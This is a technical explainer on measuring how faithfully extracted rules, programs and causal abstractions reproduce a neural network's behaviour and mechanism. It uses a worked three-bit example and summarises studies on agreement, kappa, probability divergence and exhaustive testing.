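# Measuring how faithfully an extracted heuristic reproduces a neural network's behaviour

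## What is being compared, and what each kind of heuristic claims

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs on example inputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the steps that the trained network follows, and reading its weights explains very little, since there may be several million of them. Researchers therefore look for shorter descriptions, such as a list of if-then rules, a few lines of code, a diagram of causes and effects, or a sentence of English. An extracted heuristic is any such description drawn from a trained network. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the network.

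*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when Gallant proposed expert systems whose threshold units encode conjunctions, and follows it through Towell and Shavlik, who extracted rules from a network's weights. The same paper argues that a rule fitted to a network after training leaves an "irreducible" gap in fidelity, because the rule only approximates a continuous model. This is not always true, since a network can happen to compute a short rule exactly, as the small one below does. Still, one should expect a gap in a network of realistic size, and anyone who offers a heuristic should report how large the gap is, which depends on what is being compared.

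### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The unit's output for a given input is its activation. Information can also be spread across several units. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model in which two units jointly encode two input bits in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees, so an observer has to undo the rotation to read either bit. "Activation" therefore also refers to the value along a direction in a layer, which is a weighted sum of several units' activations.

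Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which compares an output with the right answer and is lower for better outputs. For a network that outputs probabilities, a common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. This loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. In an intervention, an experimenter overwrites an activation in a running network with another value, lets the later layers compute from it, and observes the output.

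The three-bit network has three inputs, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. Its single hidden unit computes h = b AND c, and its output is a AND h, so the output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1. The network can be built from threshold units, with h switching on when b + c exceeds 1.5 and the output switching on when a + h exceeds 1.5. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, both h and the output are 0. If an experimenter overwrites h with 1, the output becomes 1, even though c is still 0.

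Suppose we have four candidate heuristics for this network. Rule A always outputs 0. Rule B outputs a AND c, ignoring b. Rule C computes a AND b, then combines the result with c. Rule D computes b AND c, then combines the result with a. There are only eight inputs, so one table can show everything the network and the rules do.

| a b c | h | Network's output | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C, first step | Rule C, answer | Rule D, first step | Rule D, answer |
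|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rules C and D are the same function, because the grouping of a chain of ANDs doesn't affect the result. Their first steps differ on the inputs 0 1 1 and 1 1 0, and h matches Rule D's column on both, so only Rule D describes how the network computes its answer.

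The intervention above shows the difference. Suppose the person who proposed Rule C claims that the network stores the value of a AND b in h. On the input 1 1 0, that value is already 1, so setting it to 1 should change nothing, and Rule C's output is still 0. But when h is set to 1, the network outputs 1. Relabelling the values of h does not solve the problem, because h is 0 on both 0 0 0 and 1 1 0, while a AND b is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second. Geiger and colleagues note that the proposed correspondence does not hold in a case like this, where one internal state would need to have two meanings.

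### Right answers, the network's answers, the network's steps

People often confuse three ways of judging a heuristic. Accuracy is how well its answers match the correct ones. Fidelity of behaviour is how well its answers match the network's, including the network's mistakes. Fidelity of mechanism is how well the heuristic's steps match the steps by which the network reaches its answers.

A rule cannot be both accurate on the task and faithful to the network on an input where the network errs. For example, the right answer to the task might be a AND c, while training left the three-bit network with a needless dependence on b, so that it outputs 0 on the input 1 0 1, where the right answer is 1. Rule B gives the right answer on every input, so it fails to describe the network on exactly the input where an auditor would most want a warning. Rule D outputs 0 there, as a description of the network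 should.

Whether fidelity or accuracy matters depends on what the heuristic is for. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) distinguish two aims of rule extraction. Fidelity is the standard when the rules are meant to explain an opaque model's predictions, while accuracy on fresh data is the standard when they are meant to replace the model with something more readable. The paper studies tree ensembles, which are large collections of decision trees, rather than neural networks, but the distinction carries over. Bonasera and Carrizosa observe that earlier work on rules from tree ensembles reported predictive performance and neglected fidelity.

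A subtler mistake is to infer fidelity from accuracy. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which presents a system for extracting logical rules from neural networks, reasons that if rules closely mirror their network, the two accuracies should be close, then treats the high accuracy of its rules as a demonstration of high fidelity. The first claim is correct, but the second does not follow from it. In one of the paper's experiments, the networks were right on over 95% of cases and the best rules on 94%. On a task with two possible answers, a network with 95% accuracy and rules with 94% accuracy could agree on as many as 99% of inputs, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, or as few as 89%, if their mistakes do not overlap at all.

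Even a direct comparison between a heuristic's outputs and the network's can partly measure accuracy, because two systems that are both usually right will usually agree. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the size of this effect, though it compares pairs of language models rather than a heuristic and a network. The study gave eleven models yes-or-no questions and recorded how strongly each leaned towards yes. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation between the leanings was 0.66 over all questions. When the questions were split by their correct answer, it fell to 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. A good part of the apparent match was therefore agreement about the answer, which is little evidence that the two models were confident or doubtful on the same questions.

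Rules C and D illustrate the difference between behaviour and mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines behavioural study as examining input–output pairs over a finite test set, and mechanistic study as examining the activations and weights that produce the outputs. It notes that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run very different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. In practice, a test set never covers every input, so a difference in mechanism that has no effect on the test set may lead to different behaviour later.

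With Rules C and D that cannot happen, because the table has no more lines. Someone who only wants to predict outputs can use either rule, but the choice matters to anyone who wants to monitor or edit the network's internals. An engineer who trusts Rule C and watches h to learn whether a and b are both on will get wrong readings, and her edits to h will have effects she did not foresee.

Some measures do not test the mechanism, even though their names suggest they do. Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, which concerns the decision process. They report that the usual general-purpose way to assess internal fidelity is to rank the input features by importance in both models and correlate the two rankings. If the importances are computed from inputs and outputs alone, Rules C and D must receive identical rankings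 because they are the same function, so the measure would pass both.

Observing a network's internals without disturbing them is not enough either. Chlenski and colleagues compared attention patterns, the weights by which a language model draws on different parts of its prompt, across five open models and found them very similar (median squared correlation 0.904). They also deleted sentences from the prompts and recorded how each model's leaning changed. One model's attention predicted almost nothing about another's response to the deletions (median 0.005). An internal quantity can be stable, easy to read and similar across models but reveal very little about what drives the output, so the stricter tests of mechanism rely on intervention.

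None of these comparisons justifies an inference from the network to the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine scientists who train a network on some phenomenon, extract an explanation and present it as a finding about the phenomenon. They object that accuracy is checked only against the phenomenon's outcomes and fidelity only against the network. Neither is checked against the phenomenon's own structure, so even perfect scores on both would not reveal that structure. The toy case supports their objection. Even if the three-bit network were right on every input and Rule D described it exactly, we would not know whether the phenomenon combines b with c first, or a with b. Oh and Jin allow that a faithful description can suggest a hypothesis about the world, provided that outside theory or experiment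 supports it. They also warn against the common shortcut of checking an explanation against human annotations of which features ought to matter, because this tests fidelity only on the assumption that the network already reflects the world.

### What each written form commits its author to

The same heuristic can take several written forms, and the form affects which tests it can face.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the reader tries in order until one applies. Rule B as a rule list is: if a is 0, answer 0; otherwise, if c is 0, answer 0; otherwise, answer 1. The list predicts the network's answer for every input, and these predictions can be tested by measuring agreement with the network on held-out inputs (drawn like those used for the extraction, but kept out of it) or on shifted ones (drawn differently). The list puts a before c only as an order for the reader to follow.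 Without an alignment (a stated mapping from parts of the heuristic to parts of the network), a rule list implies nothing about the network's internals, so no result from inside the network can count for or against it.

Geiger and colleagues make the same point about LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input. The fitted model may have plenty of internal structure, as a decision tree can, but the fidelity score measures only how well its outputs match the network's. Networks that behave the same way and work differently inside get the same explanation. LIME's proponents count this as an advantage, though it is the central problem if the question is about mechanism.

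Programs are harder to classify because their steps may or may not be meant to describe the network's own. Early work of this kind, which Barez and colleagues count as a forerunner of today's research, extracted finite-state automata (simple machines that move between a fixed set of states) from recurrent networks. Rule C can be written as a program that sets x to a AND b, then returns x AND c. Rule D sets x to b AND c, then returns x AND a. If an author offers such a program only as a convenient way to write down a function, Rules C and D are equally good, and only agreement with the network matters. An author who claims that the network follows the program's steps must also supply an alignment that gives the location of x in the network, which makes interventions possible.

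She also has to say how detailed a version of the procedure she means. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping them. A full description has a variable for every comparison, every value being moved and every partly sorted list. A coarser one keeps only the lists, and the coarsest keeps only the map from unsorted to sorted lists. All of these correctly describe the same algorithm, but a network could match the coarsest description without matching the full one.

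A causal model with an alignment leaves the least room for such doubts. The model consists of variables, the values each may take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. In Geiger and colleagues' definition, an alignment assigns each variable a separate group of units in the network, translates that group's activations into values of the variable, and sets the leftover units aside. In one of their examples, a network receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The heuristic has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second pair. The alignment places the first variable in four hidden units of the first layer and the second in the other four, and ignores the rest of the hidden units. For the three-bit network, Rule D's alignment simply matches x to h, with 0 meaning 0 and 1 meaning 1.

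A claim that covers this much can be wrong in many more ways, because it predicts the network's output after every intervention that the alignment can translate. It can be tested with every method that works for a rule list, and also with the two main tests of mechanism. Interchange-intervention accuracy is measured by moving internal values from one input's run into another's. Causal scrubbing replaces activations that the heuristic treats as equivalent and reports the damage as a share of loss recovered.

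Text is the least precise form of heuristic. It can describe behaviour, as in "The network outputs 1 only when everything is on", or an activation, as in "h detects b and c together". Short descriptions of single units are common, and they usually contain more claims than they appear to. According to Barez and colleagues, we can conclude that a neuron stands for the concept blue only if its activation is high whenever the word "blue" occurs, its activation stays near zero otherwise, and manipulating it pushes the model's outputs towards or away from blue things. A description that is right about the first condition may be wrong about the second or third. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and the survey cites doubts about whether every internal computation can be described faithfully in ordinary language.

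A sentence also yields no numbers by itself. A simulator, which can be a person or a language model, has to read the sentence and predict activations or outputs from it. The resulting score depends on both the sentence and the simulator.

The sentence may also be ambiguous in a way no simulator can fix. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the form of an explanation does not determine what it claims. They discuss rationales, which pick out some of the input features as the reasons for a decision. For the input 1 1 1, the rationale might be "because of b". This is true if it means that the output depends on b, because setting b to 0 changes the output to 0. It is false if it means that b is enough to support the output, because the network outputs 0 when b is 1 and the other two inputs are 0. Both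 readings are natural, and standard metrics exist for each.

### The choices behind any score

Shanklin and colleagues use cases of this sort to take fidelity metrics apart. On their account a metric is fixed by a choice of comparisons, a rule for assessing each comparison, and a rule for aggregating the assessments into one number. In their notation, for an explanation e of a model's output on input x, where s is the numerical score that the model gives to that output:

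Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν is the distribution from which the comparisons ω are drawn, ℓ is the assessment and A is the aggregation, most often a mean. The paper rewrites eight published metrics in this form and finds that each rewritten metric ranks explanations in the same order as the original, so the eight metrics differ in their choices of ν, ℓ and A.

The choices can reverse a conclusion about which factors matter most. American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the rejection. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. A procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits joint effects evenly,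 so it assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, and a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor that the notice names. Both calculations are correct, but the procedure averages over the many orders in which factors could change, while the objection changes one factor at a time.

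From this, Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between metrics is not measurement error, so better estimation would not remove it. The general requirement that an explanation be accurate about the model does not specify exactly what the explanation claims. The evaluator has to specify that and justify the choice by how the explanation will be used. Once those choices are made, the explanation still either meets the standard or does not.

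Their framework covers only explanations of single decisions, given as feature scores or rationales, and tests that vary the model's inputs without changing the model. They say explicitly that evaluations which intervene on the model need additional structure. Applying the framework to a heuristic for a whole network, or to a test that overwrites activations, is therefore an extension. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction, a graded notion of fidelity for causal models, gives this extension some independent support. It requires a probability distribution over interventions, a function that measures how similar the resulting states are, and a statistic that summarizes the results. These are nearly the same choices as in the original framework, with interventions in place of input comparisons.

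Rule B shows why these choices matter. It differs from the network only on the input 1 0 1, so the comparisons will miss the fault if they come from a setting in which b is always 1 when a and c are. The result also depends on whether a match means the same final answer, the same probability behind it, or the same internal value as well. Rule C matches the network on the final answer but not on the internal value. A rare failure has little effect on a mean but can determine the worst case. Geiger and colleagues mention earlier work by Beckers and others that takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of an average, which seems the better choice where a single bad case is dangerous.

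An experimenter has to settle several things before computing a score. The first is the input domain, the set of inputs on which the heuristic is meant to hold. The second is the target output, since a heuristic for a classifier's top answer is a different claim from a heuristic for its probabilities. If the claim concerns mechanism, the experimenter also has to settle the alignment, and anyone who tries many alignments and keeps the best should score it on inputs not used in the search. The last is the pass mark. Geiger and colleagues leave it as a free cut-off, which is reasonable in a definition, but an experimenter who picks the cut-off after seeing the score can make any heuristic pass.

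*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines networks that make predictions from tables of data, sets unusually explicit criteria for calling a rule a faithful surrogate for a model. The rule's predicted probabilities must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more on held-out data, averaged over 49 datasets, and its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's. The rule must also agree with the model on individual examples after a correction for chance (Cohen's kappa), because a rule can match the model's accuracy while being right on different examples. Finally, it must still match the model after an intervention that preserves only the components named in the rule. The cut-offs of 0.85 and 3 points are conventions, so the study varies both and recounts how many rules pass.

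## Measuring agreement on held-out inputs

The easiest way to test a heuristic is to run it and the network on inputs that weren't used in the extraction, and count how often they give the same answer. This doesn't require examining the inside of the network. The test grew out of rule extraction. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the input) to imitate a trained network. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes how TREPAN queries the network for labels, uses them to find the best question at each branch, and adds examples with feature values that are rare in the training data. Because the tree learns from the network's labels, the network's answers are the natural standard for judging it.

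The score is a simple share:

agreement = (inputs on which heuristic and network give the same answer) / (all inputs tested)

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) call this formula fidelity in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*. They applied it to rules extracted from logistic regressions and random forests, but the formula does not depend on the kind of model.

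### The procedure, worked on eight inputs

1. Set some inputs aside before extracting the heuristic. Inputs that the network never saw in training are best, because a network makes few mistakes on its training data and its mistakes are informative. Remove any that duplicate inputs used in the extraction.
2. Finish the heuristic. To choose between several versions, use a separate validation set, as Ramon and colleagues do when they tune their rules, so that the choice does not inflate the final score.
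3. Run the heuristic and the network on every input set aside. Record both answers, the network's probabilities and, if known, the correct answer.
4. Compute agreement, kappa, agreement on the network's errors, and a measure that compares probabilities.
5. Report the number of inputs, and the number of network errors among them, next to the scores.

For the three-bit network, we can use all eight inputs and treat each as equally likely. Suppose again that the correct answer is a AND c, so that the network errs only on 1 0 1.

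| Heuristic | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Agreement on the network's one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| Rule B | 7 of 8 | 0.6875 | 0.6 | 0 of 1 |
| Rule C | 8 of 8 | 0.78125 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Rule D | 8 of 8 | 0.78125 | 1 | 1 of 1 |

Rules A and B have the same agreement, but Rule A reaches it by always answering 0, which is the network's answer on seven of the eight inputs. Kappa corrects for this by accounting for the agreement expected by chance. For each possible answer, the share of inputs on which the network gives it is multiplied by the share on which the heuristic gives it, and the sum of these products is the chance agreement. For Rule A this is 1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 1 = 0.875, which equals its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0. Rule B answers 1 on two inputs, so its chance agreement is 1/8 × 2/8 + 7/8 × 6/8 = 0.6875 and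 its kappa is (0.875 − 0.6875) / (1 − 0.6875) = 0.6.

Rules C and D, being the same function, get full marks in every column, and no score based on outputs could separate them.

Lopsided answers like the three-bit network's are common in practice. In one of Ramon and colleagues' data sets, the task is to identify news posts about atheism, which make up 4.24% of the posts. A rule that always answers "no" would agree about 96% of the time with any classifier that flags posts at roughly that rate. For such cases, Ramon and colleagues suggest computing an F-score against the model's answers. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the heuristic's positive answers that match the model's) and recall (the fraction of the model's positive answers that the heuristic reproduces). Rule A never answers 1, so its recall is 0 and, by the usual convention, its F-score is also 0. Rule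 B has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F-score is 2/3.

Kappa is hard to interpret without the raw agreement, since the same agreement can produce very different values. If heuristic and network agree on 95% of inputs and each answers 1 half the time, kappa is 0.9. If they still agree on 95% but each answers 1 on only 4% of inputs, kappa falls to about 0.35. If both give the same answer on every input in the sample, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The remedy is to test on a sample with more of the rare answer and report those results separately from the ordinary sample's.

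### Agreement on the network's errors

Chance correction accounts for some answers being much more common than others, but not for the agreement that results when the heuristic and the network are both right. Measuring agreement only on inputs where the network is wrong avoids this problem. Lal and Mithal are unusual in reporting that figure.

Lal and Mithal trained small networks, with hidden layers of six and three units, on four public data sets with yes-or-no answers. The networks predicted whether an adult earns over $50,000, whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery admits a child, and whether a car is acceptable to buyers. Their method, NN2Rules, extracts rules from the network's weights. Within certain regions of the input space, each unit's output is a linear function of the inputs, and the method tracks these regions from layer to layer up to the final answer. The resulting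 list of rules agrees with the network on every input by construction, but it can be very long, with 12,802 rules for the income network. They therefore also scored a shortened list containing only the rules that apply to at least one training example, which left 553 for income.

The two comparison models were a simplified TREPAN, fitted to the network's outputs on its training data, and an ordinary decision tree, fitted to the correct labels. The ordinary tree is a useful control because it was fitted without the network's outputs. Each cell below gives agreement with the network on all test inputs, then on the inputs the network got wrong.

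| Data set | Tree fitted to correct labels | TREPAN (simplified) | NN2Rules (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 94.1% / 83.4% | 94.9% / 85.5% | 99.2% / 98.2% |
| Contraception | 82.0% / 79.8% | 93.6% / 90.4% | 95.9% / 93.3% |
| Nursery | 98.4% / 87.5% | 98.4% / 87.5% | 98.5% / 53.1% |
| Cars | 93.1% / 46.2% | 95.1% / 38.5% | 94.5% / 53.8% |

On the car data, TREPAN agrees with the network on 95.1% of test inputs but reproduces only 38.5% of the network's mistakes. The network misclassifies 3.8% of the inputs, and these account for about half of TREPAN's disagreements with it. Someone using the tree to find out why the network rejected a good car would usually get the wrong explanation.

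On the nursery data, TREPAN and the shortened rule list have almost the same overall agreement with the network, at 98.4% and 98.5%, but they differ widely on the inputs the network gets wrong. Shortening the list from 280 rules to 242 made it fail to reproduce nearly half of the network's mistakes. Lal and Mithal argue that methods that use the network's weights explain errors better than methods that learn from examples. That holds for their full list, which can't disagree with the network, but the nursery result shows that trimming the list to a readable length using training data can remove the advantage.

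On the nursery data, the control tree scored exactly the same as TREPAN in both columns, even though it was fitted without using the network. TREPAN's 98.4% on that data is therefore not evidence that it captured anything specific to this network, and even shared mistakes can come from shared training data. Fitting a heuristic of the same form to the correct labels takes very little work, and the gap between its scores and those of the extracted heuristic is more informative than either set of scores alone.

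Error counts tend to be small. The three percentages for cars correspond to 6, 5 and 7 matches out of 13, so the test set probably contained only 13 errors, and the difference between TREPAN and the shortened list is two cars. When a task has only two possible answers, a heuristic matches the network's error whenever it is also wrong, so a bad enough heuristic will match often. This is how Rule A gets its full mark in the last column of the worked example. High agreement on errors counts in favour of a heuristic only if it also has a high kappa over the whole sample.

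### Comparing probabilities and other numbers

Matching answers can hide a large difference in confidence. The usual measure for probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the network gives answer k the probability p_k and the heuristic gives it q_k, then for one input

KL = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

and the experimenter averages this over the inputs. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they part. Suppose the network gives answer 1 a probability of 0.9 and the heuristic gives it 0.6. Both answer 1, so agreement counts a match, but the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Had the heuristic said 0.88, it would be about 0.002.

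If a heuristic gives zero probability to an output to which the network gives a nonzero probability, the divergence is infinite, however well the two agree elsewhere. Rule lists that output only 0 or 1 have this problem. One remedy is to give each rule a probability, such as the network's average probability over the extraction inputs that the rule covers.

Correlation avoids the infinities but ignores scale. If the network's probabilities for answer 1 on three inputs are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and the heuristic's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation is a perfect 1, though the two give different answers on the last two inputs. This is a good reason to require correlation and kappa together, as the study of tabular models in the previous section did. A stricter measure that suits any numerical output is

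R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between heuristic and network) / (variance of the network's outputs)

which is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for a heuristic that always gives the network's average. On the three inputs just mentioned it is about −0.39.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses R² to measure how well a linear formula reproduces the output of a network that predicts a number. On a data set of medical insurance costs, a linear formula fitted to the network's predictions reached an R² of 0.92 against those predictions, but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network itself scored 0.87 on the actual costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to them scored 0.78. The formula fitted to the network therefore predicted costs less accurately than the one fitted to the costs, even though it closely matched the network, which was more accurate than either.

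The direction of this result follows from the definition of least squares. The linear formula fitted to the costs has the smallest squared error of any linear formula on those costs, so a linear copy of the network can at best equal it there. The copy is fitted to the network's outputs, including its errors, and it loses the nonlinear part that made the network worth training. The size of the effect is less certain. If both formulas were exact least-squares fits to the data used for scoring, these figures would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe for insurance costs. Eshbaugh gives one figure per model on this data set, with no measure of spread.

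The figure of 0.92 is still a valid measure of fidelity. The formula summarises the network reasonably well, although it summarises insurance costs poorly.

### What counts as one answer

Many networks produce a sequence of answers. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, read a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols) and make a prediction at each position. The experimenter can count either matching positions or matching sequences, and the two agreement rates can differ widely. If a heuristic matches the network at each position with probability 0.99, independently, it matches a complete sequence of 50 positions only about 60% of the time.

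Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used the stricter count in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their method first rewrites a trained transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The rewriting is exact if a linear step can replace the network's normalisation step, which rescales activations between layers. The resulting programs are very long, and a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string became 16,201,616 lines. The method then uses interventions to find and remove lines that have little effect on the output, and replaces tables of numbers with simple named operations where it can. This reduced the 16,201,616 lines to three.

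Huang and colleagues decide whether a shortened program still describes the network by computing its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two match. A program matches the network on an input only if its top prediction is the same at every position that counted in the network's training. For networks trained to list all the symbols that may legally come next, the program must agree with the network at every position on whether each symbol is allowed. Decompilation succeeds if some program matches on at least 90% of inputs, and the shortest such program becomes the heuristic.

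They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and measured match accuracy on random inputs of up to 150, so the sample includes lengths on which many networks had started to fail. Of eleven algorithmic tasks, eight produced a network that passed:

- finding the most frequent symbol, finding the majority bit, and a version with three interleaved majority problems
- sorting and counting
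- copying a sequence without repeated tokens, copying it in reverse, and copying one in which no pair of neighbouring tokens recurs

The networks for copying with repeats, parity (whether the number of 1s is even) and binary addition did not pass. On 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as brackets properly nested up to some depth), nine networks passed.

Huang and colleagues connect these results with a conjecture that transformers keep working on longer inputs because they implement short programs. In their main comparison, the algorithmic tasks fit this conjecture perfectly, since every network that handled long inputs passed and every other network failed. The languages fit less well. All three networks that could not handle long inputs failed, but so did five of the fourteen that could. The fit on the algorithmic tasks was also imperfect when they trained ten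 networks per task from different random starts. On the interleaved majority task, two networks passed although none of the ten handled long inputs. On the task of copying without recurring pairs, all ten handled long inputs but only seven passed.

Some of this looseness may come from the 90% pass mark, which Huang and colleagues say they chose by common sense. They count one bracket language as a success, although its best program scored slightly under 90% at an early stage of the simplification and rose above it later. A program that just passes can still differ from the network somewhere in one sequence out of ten. Because the method keeps the shortest program that passes, many of the final programs probably score closer to 90% than longer ones would.

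The choice of inputs matters as much. Six of the failed networks were almost perfect on inputs up to length 50 and poor on longer ones. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on inputs up to length 50, three of the six passed. For the other three, they found no short program that matched the network even on these shorter inputs.

*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows how large the gap between per-position and per-sequence scores can get. It examines Transformer Programs, which are transformers with a restricted design that lets software print the learned computation as Python code. Its scores measure accuracy rather than agreement, because it compares the programs with the task's correct answers and not with a separate network, but the choice between counting positions and counting sequences affects both measures in the same way.

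| Task | Positions correct | Complete sequences correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Adding two numbers, with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Adding two numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The addition program gets only about one in 37 sums right, though a reader who saw only the first column would think it gets most of them right.

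Lee and colleagues also report something close to a fidelity test. During training, a Transformer Program blends several options at each choice, gradually sharpening the blend toward one of them. Extraction then keeps only one option at each choice. Partway through one run on addition, the blended network got 90.50% of sequences completely right, while the program extracted from the same weights got the digits of the answer right in 14.16% of cases. The program was scored on fewer positions than the network, so stricter scoring does not explain the drop.

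An accuracy gap this wide rules out fidelity, although close accuracies would not establish it, as the previous section showed. If both figures hold for the same inputs, the program and the network can agree on at most about 24% of them, namely the 14% that both get right and the 9.5% that the network gets wrong. Code extracted directly from a network's weights still needs to be tested against the network, even when the code is readable.

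### What a sample with no disagreements can show

Suppose a heuristic matches the network on all n independent inputs in a sample. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the heuristic matches the network on all of 300 inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%. With 2,000 inputs, the bound falls to 0.15%.

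The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and only if the experimenter chose the heuristic before drawing the sample. Someone who tests 100 heuristics on the same inputs is more likely to find one that matches the network on all of them by chance. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/100 in the calculation corrects for this and raises the bound to about 7.6/n.

Lee and colleagues found a program with an error rare enough to fall below such a bound. Its task was to label each item in a list with how many times that item occurs. The lists had one to seven items drawn from six symbols, and the program got every list in its test sample right. A logic solver then found a list on which the program failed, made up of seven copies of the symbol 4. The correct label at every position is 7, but the program gave 6.

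Reading the code revealed the reason. The program counted to seven correctly, but 7 was not among its output labels because no list in its training data had that answer. The list of seven 4s used only symbols and a length that training allowed.

Lee and colleagues tested a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, on all 335,922 possible lists. It failed on 42: all six lists of seven identical symbols, and 36 of the 216 lists in which the most common symbol occurred six times. The missing label explains only the first six errors, since the network could answer 6.

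A failure rate of 42 in 335,922 is about 0.0125%. An experimenter who drew 2,000 lists uniformly at random would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time. Her 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 0.15%, would then be correct, but she would not know that the network gets every list of seven identical symbols wrong. She would need about 24,000 lists for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The same arithmetic applies to disagreements between a heuristic and a network, because it depends only on how rare they are.

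When the input domain is small, checking every input is better than sampling. Lal and Mithal's car data allow only 1,728 feature combinations and their nursery data 12,960, so anyone could compare a rule list with their networks on every possible input within seconds.

Exhaustive checks also reveal when a repair causes errors elsewhere. Five histogram networks got all 335,922 lists right after retraining with more examples of high counts. Lee and colleagues tried a similar repair on networks that sort lists, where there are 19,530 possible inputs. Every retrained network correctly sorted lists of six identical symbols, the case the repair was meant to fix, but the average number of failures across all inputs rose from 11 to about 48. Patching a heuristic to fix a counterexample can also introduce new errors, which retesting only on that counterexample would miss.

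Running every input soon becomes impractical as the domain grows. A solver can sometimes cover a domain without doing so, but it works on a logical translation of the program, so a finding of no disagreements is only as reliable as the translation. Solvers can also become slow as inputs get longer. On a harder version of the counting task, Lee and colleagues' solver needed about 100 minutes at one input length and had not finished after eight hours at the next, so they went back to running the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length.

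Even when every disagreement is known, the percentage agreement depends on how the inputs are weighted. Rule B matches the network on 7 of the 8 possible inputs when each counts equally. If the input 1 0 1, where they disagree, makes up 40% of the cases in use, agreement falls to 60% for the same rule and network.

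## Testing agreement on shifted and deliberately chosen inputs

Suppose a always equals b in the data available for the three-bit network, so that only 0 0 0, 0 0 1, 1 1 0 and 1 1 1 occur, and 1 0 1 never does. Rule B, which is a AND c, then matches the network on all four inputs, and so does the rule b AND c. A larger sample from the same source would not help, because nobody can tell two features apart in data where they always vary together.

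| Heuristic | Inputs with a = b | Inputs with a ≠ b | 1 0 1, 0 1 1 and 1 1 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A (always 0) | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Rule B (a AND c) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| b AND c | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Rules C and D | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

Rule B agrees with the network on 3 of the 4 inputs where a and b differ. Rule A agrees on all 4, but only because the network outputs 0 on all of them. Kappa doesn't help here because it is 0 for Rule B and undefined for Rule A.

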